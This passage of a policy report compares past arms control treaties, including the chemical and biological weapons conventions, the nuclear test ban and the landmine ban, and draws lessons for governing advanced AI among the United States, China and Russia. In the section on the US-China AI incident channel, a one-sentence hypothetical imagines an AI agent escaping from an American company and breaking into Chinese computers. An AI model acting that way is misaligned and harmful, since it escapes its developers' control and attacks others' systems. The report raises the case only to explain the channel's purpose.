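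### The founder that cheated

The biological convention came first because Britain proposed in 1968 that negotiators separate germ weapons from chemical ones and address them first. The Soviet Union opposed this until March 1971. That August, it and the United States submitted identical drafts. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The Soviet Union was one of the three states that kept the treaty's official documents.

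The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union did not want foreign inspectors, and the United States thought it could do without them because it had already given up its own germ weapons and believed other countries' germ weapons had little military value. A party that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

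The Soviet government expanded its germ weapons programme in the same years. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian drugs and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, which prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. Former Soviet scientists have said that their superiors assumed the United States was cheating too. The United States had stopped, but without inspections it could not prove this convincingly.

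In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980 but had no right to visit, and some Western scientists found the meat story plausible. American and Russian researchers disproved it after 1992, when they could talk to the victims' families. They mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

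Wasil and colleagues note that defectors exposed the Soviet programme, which the convention itself had not revealed. The first important defector was Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who fled to Britain in 1989. Britain and the United States then pressed the Soviet leadership in private. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had continued in breach of the convention and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

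Yeltsin ordered the work to stop, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that each could visit the others' sites. The visits ended within a few years, largely because Russia wouldn't open its military laboratories. The American government has since accused Russia of keeping an offensive programme, which Russia denies, and nobody has been able to settle the matter by inspection.

### The attempts to add inspections

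From 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories, accept visits to some of them and allow investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and refused to continue the talks. It argued that the checks were too weak to catch a determined cheat but intrusive enough to expose the secrets of its companies and biodefence laboratories.

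The technical part of this argument was reasonable, since germ stocks are easy to destroy and regrow. But the draft might still have made cheating riskier, and the United States offered no other form of inspection. That September *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects, including a test of a germ bomb that contained no live germs. The government said the projects were legal and defensive. Other states had only its word for this, much as the United States had only the Soviet Union's word in 1979.

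The other parties were free to finish a protocol among themselves. They gave up, partly because few saw the point of an inspection system without the country that had the largest biotechnology industry.

Russia later used the complaint procedure for propaganda. In 2022 it made the only formal complaint in the convention's history, accusing the United States of developing germ weapons in Ukraine. It had no credible evidence, and the Security Council refused to investigate. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and ten members abstained.

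The parties returned to the subject later that year by setting up a working group on seven topics, including verification. The group decides by consensus. In recent sessions, Russia and Iran have been the two delegations objecting to its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). States also disagree about trade. Importing countries want easier access to biological equipment and knowledge, while exporting countries want to keep their right to refuse sales that might help a weapons programme. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes this issue as deeply contested.

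By the end of August 2026 the group had spent 55 working days on substance, and delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But the agreed paragraphs bind nobody unless the whole report passes. The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

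If adopted, the draft would create one body to review scientific developments and another to help poorer countries, but it would not introduce inspections. On verification, the parties agree only that their 2027 review conference should set up another group to discuss it, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026). Talks on checking compliance would then resume 26 years after the United States ended the last ones.

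### Trump's AI proposal

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". This was a surprise because the United States had opposed verification for more than two decades. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised the parties to use the political opening and worry less about the details. Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?* suggested that the proposal might give Washington and Moscow something to discuss besides Ukraine.

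The proposal has produced little since. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* notes that Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject in a 58-minute speech and that the government published no plan. In December 2025 a senior American official, Thomas DiNanno, told delegates in Geneva that AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research and screen DNA orders. He said AI might eventually support verification too, but he did not describe a system for this. Russia had blocked the agenda of that week's official meeting, which lasted one day.

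American diplomats have since taken part cautiously in the talks on verification. In February 2026 they proposed that any system should check only compliance with the ban and the duty to destroy old weapons. Many other states wanted it to cover more of the convention. In August the United States questioned a reference to "legally-binding" measures.

AI could help analysts compare a country's reports with its scientific papers and equipment purchases. But the convention doesn't oblige states to provide most of this information, and a government with a secret programme would withhold or falsify it. The researchers who explained the Sverdlovsk outbreak needed a map and interviews with the victims' families. They had previously lacked access to the city, and better software could not have provided it.

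### Comparing the two treaties

| | Chemical convention | Biological convention |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 193 | 189 in May 2025 |
| Checks on declared sites | OPCW inspections | None |
| Decisions | Two-thirds vote if consensus fails | Consensus in practice |
| Complaints about a breach | To the OPCW, or the Security Council in grave cases | To the Security Council |
| Largest known breach by a party | Syria's attacks on its own population | The Soviet weapons programme |
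| What exposed it | Survivors, samples and international investigators | Defectors |
| Response under the treaty | Suspension of Syria's voting rights | None |

Nearly every country has joined both treaties, but some members still broke them. Enforcement was stronger where a treaty had inspectors and could act without unanimity. The OPCW, which enforces the chemical treaty, linked Syrian aircraft and military units to chemical attacks, and its members punished the government over Russian and Chinese objections. The biological convention has no inspectors. The Soviet weapons programme continued for about 17 years after that treaty took effect, and no international body ever ruled on it.

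Inspectors worked best when a major power wanted to comply, as the United States and Russia did when they destroyed their declared stocks, and achieved much less when one didn't. Both countries have remained in the chemical and biological conventions, but both have damaged the chemical one. Russia did so by shielding Syria and, if Western and Ukrainian findings are right, by breaking the convention itself. The United States did so by paying late and placing special conditions on inspections. It also did more than any other state to keep inspectors out of the biological convention.

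Their membership still had some value. Russia would probably not have destroyed 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under foreign supervision if it had stayed outside the convention. A few grams of undeclared Novichok are much less dangerous to the world than that stockpile was, so the convention removed most of the danger despite the cheating.

Pathogens and AI models are different, because one hidden vial or file can replace everything that was destroyed. A treaty on either would therefore have to detect small violations better than the chemical convention has.

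### Why the analogy is limited

Governments had less reason to keep chemical and biological weapons than they have to keep nuclear weapons or develop AI. Poison gas depends on the wind, and troops with masks and protective suits can survive it, although the suits slow them down. Germs act slowly and may infect the attacker's own side. The United States and the Soviet Union could also deter each other with nuclear weapons, so neither needed chemical or biological ones for deterrence.

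Of the chemical convention's 193 members, 185 (96%) declared no stockpile. Most had nothing to give up, so the membership figure is less impressive than it looks. States that valued the weapons more have behaved differently. Egypt and Israel never joined the chemical convention, and Syria joined only under threat of attack. The Soviet Union thought germ weapons were useful enough to justify breaking the biological convention.

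Nuclear weapons are a harder case than chemical or biological weapons because the states that have them consider them essential to their survival. Advanced AI is harder because the United States and China expect it to increase both their wealth and their military power. They would lose far more by stopping than the American army lost by destroying old gas shells. Most other countries could accept limits without closing a laboratory of their own, since few can build the best models.

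American chemical firms supported the 1993 convention because they made their money from plastics, medicines and pesticides, which it left legal. A treaty that limited the training of advanced AI would restrict AI companies' main product. Some of those companies' leaders have called for slower development, but a binding limit would cost the companies much more than inspections cost a pesticide plant.

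The two conventions are therefore better evidence for narrow AI rules than for a general halt. A ban on using AI to design a pathogen, for example, would prohibit something few governments admit to wanting and would not affect most of the AI industry. Like the biological convention, it would be hard to verify, because anyone checking compliance would need to know what a government was doing in its secret laboratories.

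### Did the treaties create the taboo?

Defenders of the conventions reply that governments value these weapons so little partly because the treaties made them shameful. They argue that banning a weapon makes it less useful, because armies stop training with it, ambitious officers avoid it, and companies do not want to supply it. A government that uses it also risks losing foreign support.

The taboo has a long legal history. In 1899 several European powers promised not to use shells whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. The promise didn't prevent gas warfare in the First World War, but it gave people a standard for condemning it. The Geneva Protocol followed in 1925. In the Second World War the main armies in Europe had large stocks of gas but didn't use them on the battlefield.

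The behaviour of violators also supports the argument. Syria, Russia and the Soviet Union all denied breaking the rules, and none claimed a right to use these weapons. CBW Events, which reports on the biological talks, says the biological convention played a major part in keeping germ weapons from spreading as widely as many experts had feared.

This effect is hard to separate from other causes. Fear of retaliation restrained armies in the Second World War, and gas was often no better than high explosives. Italy used gas in Ethiopia from 1935, and Japan used it in China from the late 1930s, both against opponents who could not retaliate with gas. The denials may show only that lying carries little risk. Most likely, the weapons' low military value made the treaties possible, and the treaties then lowered that value further.

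If so, an agreement on AI or nuclear weapons could also change what governments want, but this would take time. Ninety-four years passed between the 1899 promise and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War before most governments agreed to the Geneva Protocol. A treaty to prevent a global catastrophe would have to work without a catastrophe first, even though one might persuade people to obey it.

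## What happened to treaties that a major power stayed out of?

Every major power joined the chemical and biological weapons conventions. Four other arms treaties have lacked at least one major power: the nuclear test ban, the nuclear weapons ban, the landmine ban and, for its first 22 years, the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nuclear tests have almost stopped even though the test ban has no legal force. The nuclear weapons ban is in force but has not eliminated any warheads.

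### The test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions of any size. President Clinton signed it on 24 September 1996, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. In October 1999 the Senate rejected it, with 51 votes against and 48 of the 67 votes in favour that it needed. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests, and that the United States might one day have to test its ageing warheads to be sure they worked. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted the same legal position as the United States.

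Nuclear testing became rare anyway. States carried out more than 2,000 tests before the treaty opened for signature, about 40 a year. In the thirty years since, they have carried out fewer than a dozen, six of them North Korean, according to WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). India and Pakistan carried out the others in 1998. None of these three countries has signed the treaty, so no signatory is known to have broken it.

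The test-ban treaty probably helped to prolong a pause in nuclear testing that had begun for other reasons. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992, years before the treaty opened for signature. Since 1994, American laboratories have checked their warheads with supercomputers and other methods instead of test explosions.

Its monitoring network also works without American, Chinese or Russian ratification. More than 300 stations detect shock waves in the ground, sea and air, or sample the air for radioactive material. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, had a force of less than 1,000 tons of TNT. The network detected the shock at once, and a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive gas two weeks later. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the network, says it can detect even a fairly small nuclear weapon test anywhere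 in the world.

But nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect, and the current dispute is about tests that may be too small to identify from a distance. In October 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of testing secretly and ordered American tests "on an equal basis". Both countries denied the charge, and Russia's deputy foreign minister said his country would test only if the United States did so first. In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told senators that Chinese underground tests were "in the hundreds of tons", a few per cent of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. He said the government had not decided what form American testing would take, but he did not rule out full underground explosions, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*.

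Inspectors at the Chinese test site might be able to settle the question, but the treaty would allow a visit only after the United States, China and seven other states had ratified it. The American government's refusal to ratify has therefore made it harder to check the suspicion that has led it to consider a return to testing.

Floyd wants the United States, Russia and China to ratify together. That is a sensible way to handle an assurance problem, and Russia's promise to test only in response suggests that the problem is partly one of assurance. Six other states whose ratification is required would still be outside the treaty. At the end of August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was still urging governments not to resume testing, The Korea Times reported. The United States might lose if testing resumed, because it has data from more than 1,000 past tests, while China has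 data from only about 45 and would probably learn more from new ones.

### The nuclear ban treaty

In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. According to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, parties may not develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or allow another country to deploy them on their territory. The treaty has 75 parties. Another 26 states have signed but not ratified it, and 46 others sent observers to the review conference that ended in December 2026.

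No nuclear-armed state has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and neither has any country that relies on American nuclear protection, such as Japan or the NATO allies. Nearly all the parties had already promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) never to acquire nuclear weapons. They gave up very little by joining, so the ban treaty has not directly reduced the danger from existing arsenals.

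Supporters say this misses the point because they expect the treaty to make nuclear weapons shameful, as earlier treaties did with poison gas. They argue that governments usually ban a weapon before they get rid of it. They also see the treaty as an addition to the NPT and the test ban rather than a rival. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that members repeated this view at the conference.

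Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the conference was already influencing nuclear-armed governments. According to WPXI, she cited a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and a French law that widened compensation for test victims. Both are gains for the people affected, but they concern past tests. Neither country gave up a warhead, and the timing alone does not show that the conference caused either decision.

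The nuclear-armed states reject the idea of a treaty banning nuclear weapons. On the day of the 2017 vote, the United States, Britain and France said they would never join, arguing that nuclear deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. A year later, Russia and China joined them in a statement denying that the treaty could contribute to customary international law. The denial was a deliberate legal precaution, because a customary rule does not normally bind a state that has objected to it from the start.

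These governments have given the treaty's supporters little encouragement since then. China had about 270 warheads when the treaty was adopted and at least 600 by 2025. The norm could still grow, since the taboo on poison gas took decades to form, but no government is yet known to have scrapped a nuclear weapon because of the treaty.

The absence of the nuclear powers has also left the treaty without the means to disarm anyone. A nuclear power that joined would have to agree with a "competent international authority" on a timetable for destroying its weapons, but the treaty does not name that authority. The test ban's supporters built their monitoring network without waiting for that treaty to enter into force, because the network was useful to them at once. Inspectors of warhead dismantling, however, would have nothing to inspect until a nuclear-armed state joined.

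### The landmine ban

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty achieved much more without the major powers. It bans antipersonnel mines, which explode when someone steps on them or comes close. Parties must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten. The United States stayed out mainly because it wanted mines to defend South Korea, while Russia and China wanted them for their long land borders.

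The landmine treaty has no inspectors. Instead, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of private groups, publishes a yearly report on who is obeying it. More than 50 states once made antipersonnel mines. The campaign's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) still lists 12 as producers, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seemed to be actively making or developing the mines. The campaign began its reports in 1999 and confirmed no transfer of these mines between governments until late 2024, when the United States sent some to Ukraine.

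For most of that period, the United States, Russia and China all had formal bans on exporting the mines, although none had joined the treaty. The treaty's supporters credit these bans to the stigma it created. The stigma may well have helped, but the American ban dates from 1992, five years before the treaty.

Parties have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The campaign estimated that states outside the treaty had about 160 million in 1999, and it thinks they may now have fewer than 50 million. Nearly all of that drop could come from a revised estimate for China rather than from destroyed mines. The campaign had estimated China's stockpile at 110 million until China said in 2014 that it had fewer than 5 million.

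The number of people killed or injured fell steeply and then rose again. The figures below include victims of unexploded shells and bombs. They come from Article 36, a British campaign group, for 1999; Landmine Monitor (2014) for 2013; Mizzima, a Myanmar news outlet, for 2018; and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) for 2025.

| Year | Recorded casualties | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 8,807 | 24 |
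| 2013 | 3,308 | 9 |
| 2018 | 6,897 | 19 |
| 2025 | 6,929 | 19 |

The early fall in casualties was probably larger than the records show, because researchers became better at finding victims, as Landmine Monitor (2013) points out. The United States, Russia and China were outside the treaty throughout, so their absence alone cannot explain the later rise. Improvised devices caused more than half of the casualties in 2018, and these are mostly the work of rebels and other armed groups that cannot join a treaty between states. In 2025 half of all casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, two smaller countries that have never joined.

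Russia's absence damaged the treaty in a different way, by giving its neighbours a reason to leave. Russian forces have laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since the invasion of February 2022, and neighbouring countries began to ask why they should do without a weapon that Russia was using. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty. In the *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025), published by Poland's Ministry of National Defence, they wrote that their region's security had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that their armed forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister announced on 1 April that his country would leave too. He said that Finland faced no immediate military threat but wanted to be able to prepare for a changing one.

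These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history.

| State | Gave notice | Left the treaty | Plans for the mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | None, according to its defence minister in March 2025 |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Intends to develop or acquire them |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Intends to develop or acquire them |
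| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | One million, with production from 2028 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Almost 15 million, with production possibly from late 2026 |

The Polish and Finnish figures come from The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland's order alone would equal more than a quarter of all the mines that parties have destroyed.

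The five may not have needed the mines. In January 2024, Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving the treaty, and their commander said other weapons were far more efficient. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was no military need to withdraw at that time. Three months later, Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said countries in the region should decide "in solidarity", according to Euronews (2025). Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty. So the five withdrew at least partly to send a signal to Russia and to each other.

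They may have left sooner because of the treaty's withdrawal rules. A party that is at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the war ends, so a government that waited until it was attacked would be too late. Ukraine was in this position. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty for the rest of the war. It argued that Russia's invasion had broken the security assurances Ukraine received in 1994 and so fundamentally changed the circumstances in which it joined. The campaign replies that the treaty forbids these mines "under any circumstances" and does not allow suspension. Ukraine has since made and used mines, some of them 3D-printed and dropped from drones.

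The Mine Ban Treaty survives, with 162 parties. Lebanon joined during a conflict, and Croatia finished clearing its minefields in March 2026. A cleared field is safe for the farmer who owns it whatever Russia does, which is a large part of why most members have no reason to leave.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty without France and China

The NPT took effect in 1970. France and China already had nuclear weapons but did not join until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. In the 1960s some forecasters expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within twenty years, but there are nine today.

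The Non-Proliferation Treaty could work without France and China partly because it would have required little of them. Both had tested a bomb before 1967, so the treaty would have let them keep their weapons. Their main duty would have been not to help anyone else get one. The treaty depended most on restraint by countries such as West Germany, Japan and Italy, which had the industry to build a bomb but had not done so. All three joined in the 1970s.

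France said in 1968 that it would behave as if it were a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It did not always do so, but in the 1970s it joined the United States and the Soviet Union in a group that set common rules for nuclear exports. Under American pressure, it also dropped a plan to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium. China's absence did more harm. In the early 1980s, China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons. After Libya abandoned its weapons programme in 2003, inspectors found Chinese design documents there that it had bought from Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network.

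The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably survived mainly because both superpowers supported it. They submitted identical drafts in August 1967, at the height of the Vietnam War, because neither wanted more nuclear-armed states. The Soviet government was especially afraid of a West German bomb. Each superpower could also press its own allies. In the 1970s the United States made South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for their defence, stop secret work on nuclear weapons.

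The United States and the Soviet Union also worked together to enforce the rule against a state that had not joined the NPT. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet government told the United States, Western governments put pressure on South Africa, and the test did not take place. South Africa still built six bombs, but it later dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

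It is hard to say how much of the restraint the treaty caused. Countries that badly wanted a bomb could stay out, as India, Pakistan and Israel did, so the members' good record partly reflects who chose to join. Many others felt safe under American or Soviet protection, or found building one too expensive. But some states with a strong interest in the bomb did join, including Iraq and Libya, and the treaty gave other governments a legal reason to act when those two cheated.

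The absence of the three non-members has also done harm. India and Pakistan have fought several times since they both tested weapons in 1998, each time with some risk of nuclear war. In 2008 the exporting countries agreed to sell India nuclear fuel and reactors, although it had neither joined the NPT nor given up its weapons. The United States had urged them to agree because it wanted India as a partner against China. Any government that had joined partly to get access to nuclear trade could see that an important enough country might get it without joining.

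### When an absence was fatal, costly or tolerable

A treaty could not achieve its purpose when the states that stayed out owned the thing it was meant to eliminate, as is the case with the nuclear ban. A strict entry-into-force clause has kept the test ban from becoming law, but most of what that treaty was meant to achieve happened anyway, because the states outside it had their own reasons to stop testing.

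A major power's absence from a treaty was harmful when that power frightened its neighbours or supplied a country that wanted the weapon. Russia frightened its neighbours while outside the landmine treaty, and China supplied nuclear technology while outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In both cases, the number of countries in the treaty was a poor guide to the damage.

Other absences were tolerable because the outsider behaved much like a member, as France mostly did, or because members gained from their own compliance whatever the outsider did, as with mine clearance. But an outsider can stop behaving like a member without notice. Poland had to wait six months to leave the landmine treaty, while the United States, which never joined, set aside a 32-year-old policy against exporting mines with a single announcement.

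On this evidence, a treaty to limit the most advanced AI would be in the same position as the nuclear ban if the United States or China stayed out, since most of its members would have nothing to limit. Rules for safe pathogen laboratories would be more like mine clearance, because a country that prevents leaks from its own laboratories protects its own people first, even if Russia refuses to do the same.

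Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and these four are not a fair sample. Three concern nuclear weapons, and the end of the Cold War affected all of them. They are also all treaties that governments finished. The list leaves out the Baruch Plan, the proposed ban on producing fissile material and the inspection protocol for biological weapons, because negotiators gave up or got stuck when a state they thought essential refused. Counting those three, only four of seven efforts produced a treaty. The true proportion is probably lower, because governments must have dropped other ideas before proposing them, once it was clear that a major power would refuse.

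## Would the United States, China and Russia join one today?

Based on their positions in early December 2026, the United States, China and Russia would not join such a treaty today. None of the three governments has endorsed a single framework for all these technologies, and each objects to at least one set of rules that the framework would need. The United States wants a three-way treaty on nuclear weapons but opposes global rules on AI. China wants the UN to help govern AI but refuses to negotiate over its warheads. Russia offered to keep its old nuclear limits with the United States for a year but has resisted firm rules on military AI. The three have agreed on a few narrow matters, mostly through spoken promises and short statements.

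### Nuclear weapons after New START

New START, a treaty signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. It expired in February 2026 without a successor, so no treaty now caps the nuclear arsenal of any major power.

Russia had proposed that it and the United States keep to the treaty's limits for another year, but Trump did not respond, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026). American politicians had argued that keeping to the limits would make it harder for the United States to respond to China's nuclear build-up, GDN Online reported. Russia would have given up little under the proposal, because it had suspended its part in the treaty's inspections in 2023 and the United States would have had to use its own satellites to check that Russia kept to the limits.

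Daily Sabah reports that Trump wants a "new, improved and modernized" agreement that includes China. He proposed three-way negotiations when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, according to the White House summary reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China has consistently refused such talks because its arsenal is much smaller. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia probably have more than 5,000 each.

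The table applies four simple rules to these figures, rounded to 5,000 and 600.

| Rule | United States and Russia, each | China |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at today's level | Keeps 5,000 | Keeps 600 |
| Everyone gives up half | Keeps 2,500 | Keeps 300 |
| Same ceiling of 1,500 | Gives up 3,500 | May build 900 more |
| Same ceiling of 600 | Gives up 4,400 | Gives up none |

Under a freeze or an equal percentage cut, the United States and Russia would each keep about eight times as many warheads as China, and China would have agreed to that inferiority by treaty. A ceiling of 1,500 warheads each would treat all three countries alike, but it would allow a large Chinese build-up and leave the United States with 1,500 warheads against a combined 3,000 in Russia and China. A ceiling of 600 would require the United States and Russia to give up 88% of their warheads.

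Inspections would be another obstacle, especially for China. It has a smaller arsenal than the United States or Russia, so it depends more on hiding its missiles. If inspections revealed where they all were, a rival might hope to destroy them in one attack.

In November Xi called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. China can support this and still refuse three-way talks because it expects the United States and Russia to cut their larger arsenals first. That argument is getting weaker, since China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2017. But at the current ratio between its arsenal and theirs, China still has little reason to bargain.

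### What the leaders agreed at Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held the first meeting between the leaders of all three countries in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They gave no timetable and did not mention an arms reduction treaty, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

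The three governments, with Britain and France, had already published the sentence on nuclear war in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022). Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, so agreement on the sentence is a poor guide to what these governments will do next.

The declaration's passage on the principle of state consent matters more for a single framework. The leaders called the principle "of paramount importance" and said the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction, according to Republic World's *Russia, China, US Adopt 'Declaration Towards Peace', Commit To Nuclear Risk Reduction*. They were mainly objecting to the court, which has issued an arrest warrant for Putin and whose officials the United States has sanctioned. But the same principle would rule out Wilson's treaty, in which a majority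 of states could bind the rest. Putin told reporters afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply even with the declaration.

### Three positions on AI

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that week, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", short for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for all AI, including today's.) Trump has also argued that regulation would help China overtake the United States, and repeatedly said that the country leading in AI "wins".

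The Trump administration does sign international agreements on AI when they protect American companies. On 15 November the State Department announced a declaration with nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, on securing AI supply chains. The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The published text does not limit what the signatories' own developers may build.

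China's Foreign Ministry responded that AI should benefit all humanity and that countries should not form closed groups. China has held this position for several years. In 2023 it supported talks at the UN on an international institution to govern AI, and in 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation with headquarters in Shanghai.

China supports a UN role but might not accept strict limits. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development in September, the Foreign Ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Amodei had also asked the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, so the ministry was not objecting only to the slowdown. Chinese companies are also trying to win users around the world with cheap models whose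 weights anyone can download. A treaty that required developers to keep the weights of powerful models secret would hurt them more than American companies, which mostly do so already. As long as the United States refuses global rules, China can support them in principle without having to follow them.

A halt to AI development, like a freeze on warheads, would leave China behind the United States. The United States is trying to keep its lead. On 16 November it tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. Neither government has much reason to stop now, since China wants to catch up and the United States expects to stay ahead.

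Russia's position on AI is the hardest to establish because its leaders say less about it. Russia and China both belong to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose 2025 declaration supports cooperation on AI in line with a General Assembly resolution, according to Friends of Socialist China's *Tianjin Declaration advances roadmap for Shanghai Cooperation Organisation*. That resolution is about helping countries develop the skills and equipment to use AI, not about restricting dangerous systems. Russia's known objections concern weapons, and a limit on training the largest models would probably hurt it less than the United States or China because no Russian company is among the leaders in frontier AI.

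### What followed the talk of guardrails

After Shenzhen, Trump told the American broadcaster NBC that he and Xi had agreed guardrails for AI were good. The two governments had held their first AI dialogue two months earlier, in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the talks.

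Just before Xi's visit to Washington that month, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said at the White House that AI must always stay under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed by the end of the visit to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold another exchange by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

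The incident channel is meant to stop an accident or a misunderstanding from turning into a security crisis. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese computers, American officials could use the channel to explain that it was not an attack. VOA reported that in mid-November the channel was still not working and senior officials were contacting each other directly. Bessent said the two sides would use the APEC meetings to work out how to warn each other and to share methods of testing advanced models. They scheduled the next full dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

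These measures are useful, but they don't restrict what either country can build. They resemble the warning and consultation functions that a single framework could provide for several technologies, except that only two countries take part.

### Human control of military decisions

The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He called the agreement very important.

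No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China reported only that both countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, with no specific limits on military systems. The Czech outlet also asked whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or whether approving the whole operation would be enough human involvement. If approving the operation is enough, a general could order an offensive and let thousands of drones choose their own targets.

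TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. That would be difficult even with a written text, because an inspector can't tell whether an officer considered a target for ten minutes or pressed a button because a computer recommended it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on a machine's advice under the pressure of war unless governments define which decisions must remain human.

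More governments have made promises about the narrower subject of nuclear launch decisions. The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping these decisions under human control. President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23 on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the Assembly's resolutions are recommendations, so it does not legally bind nuclear-armed states.

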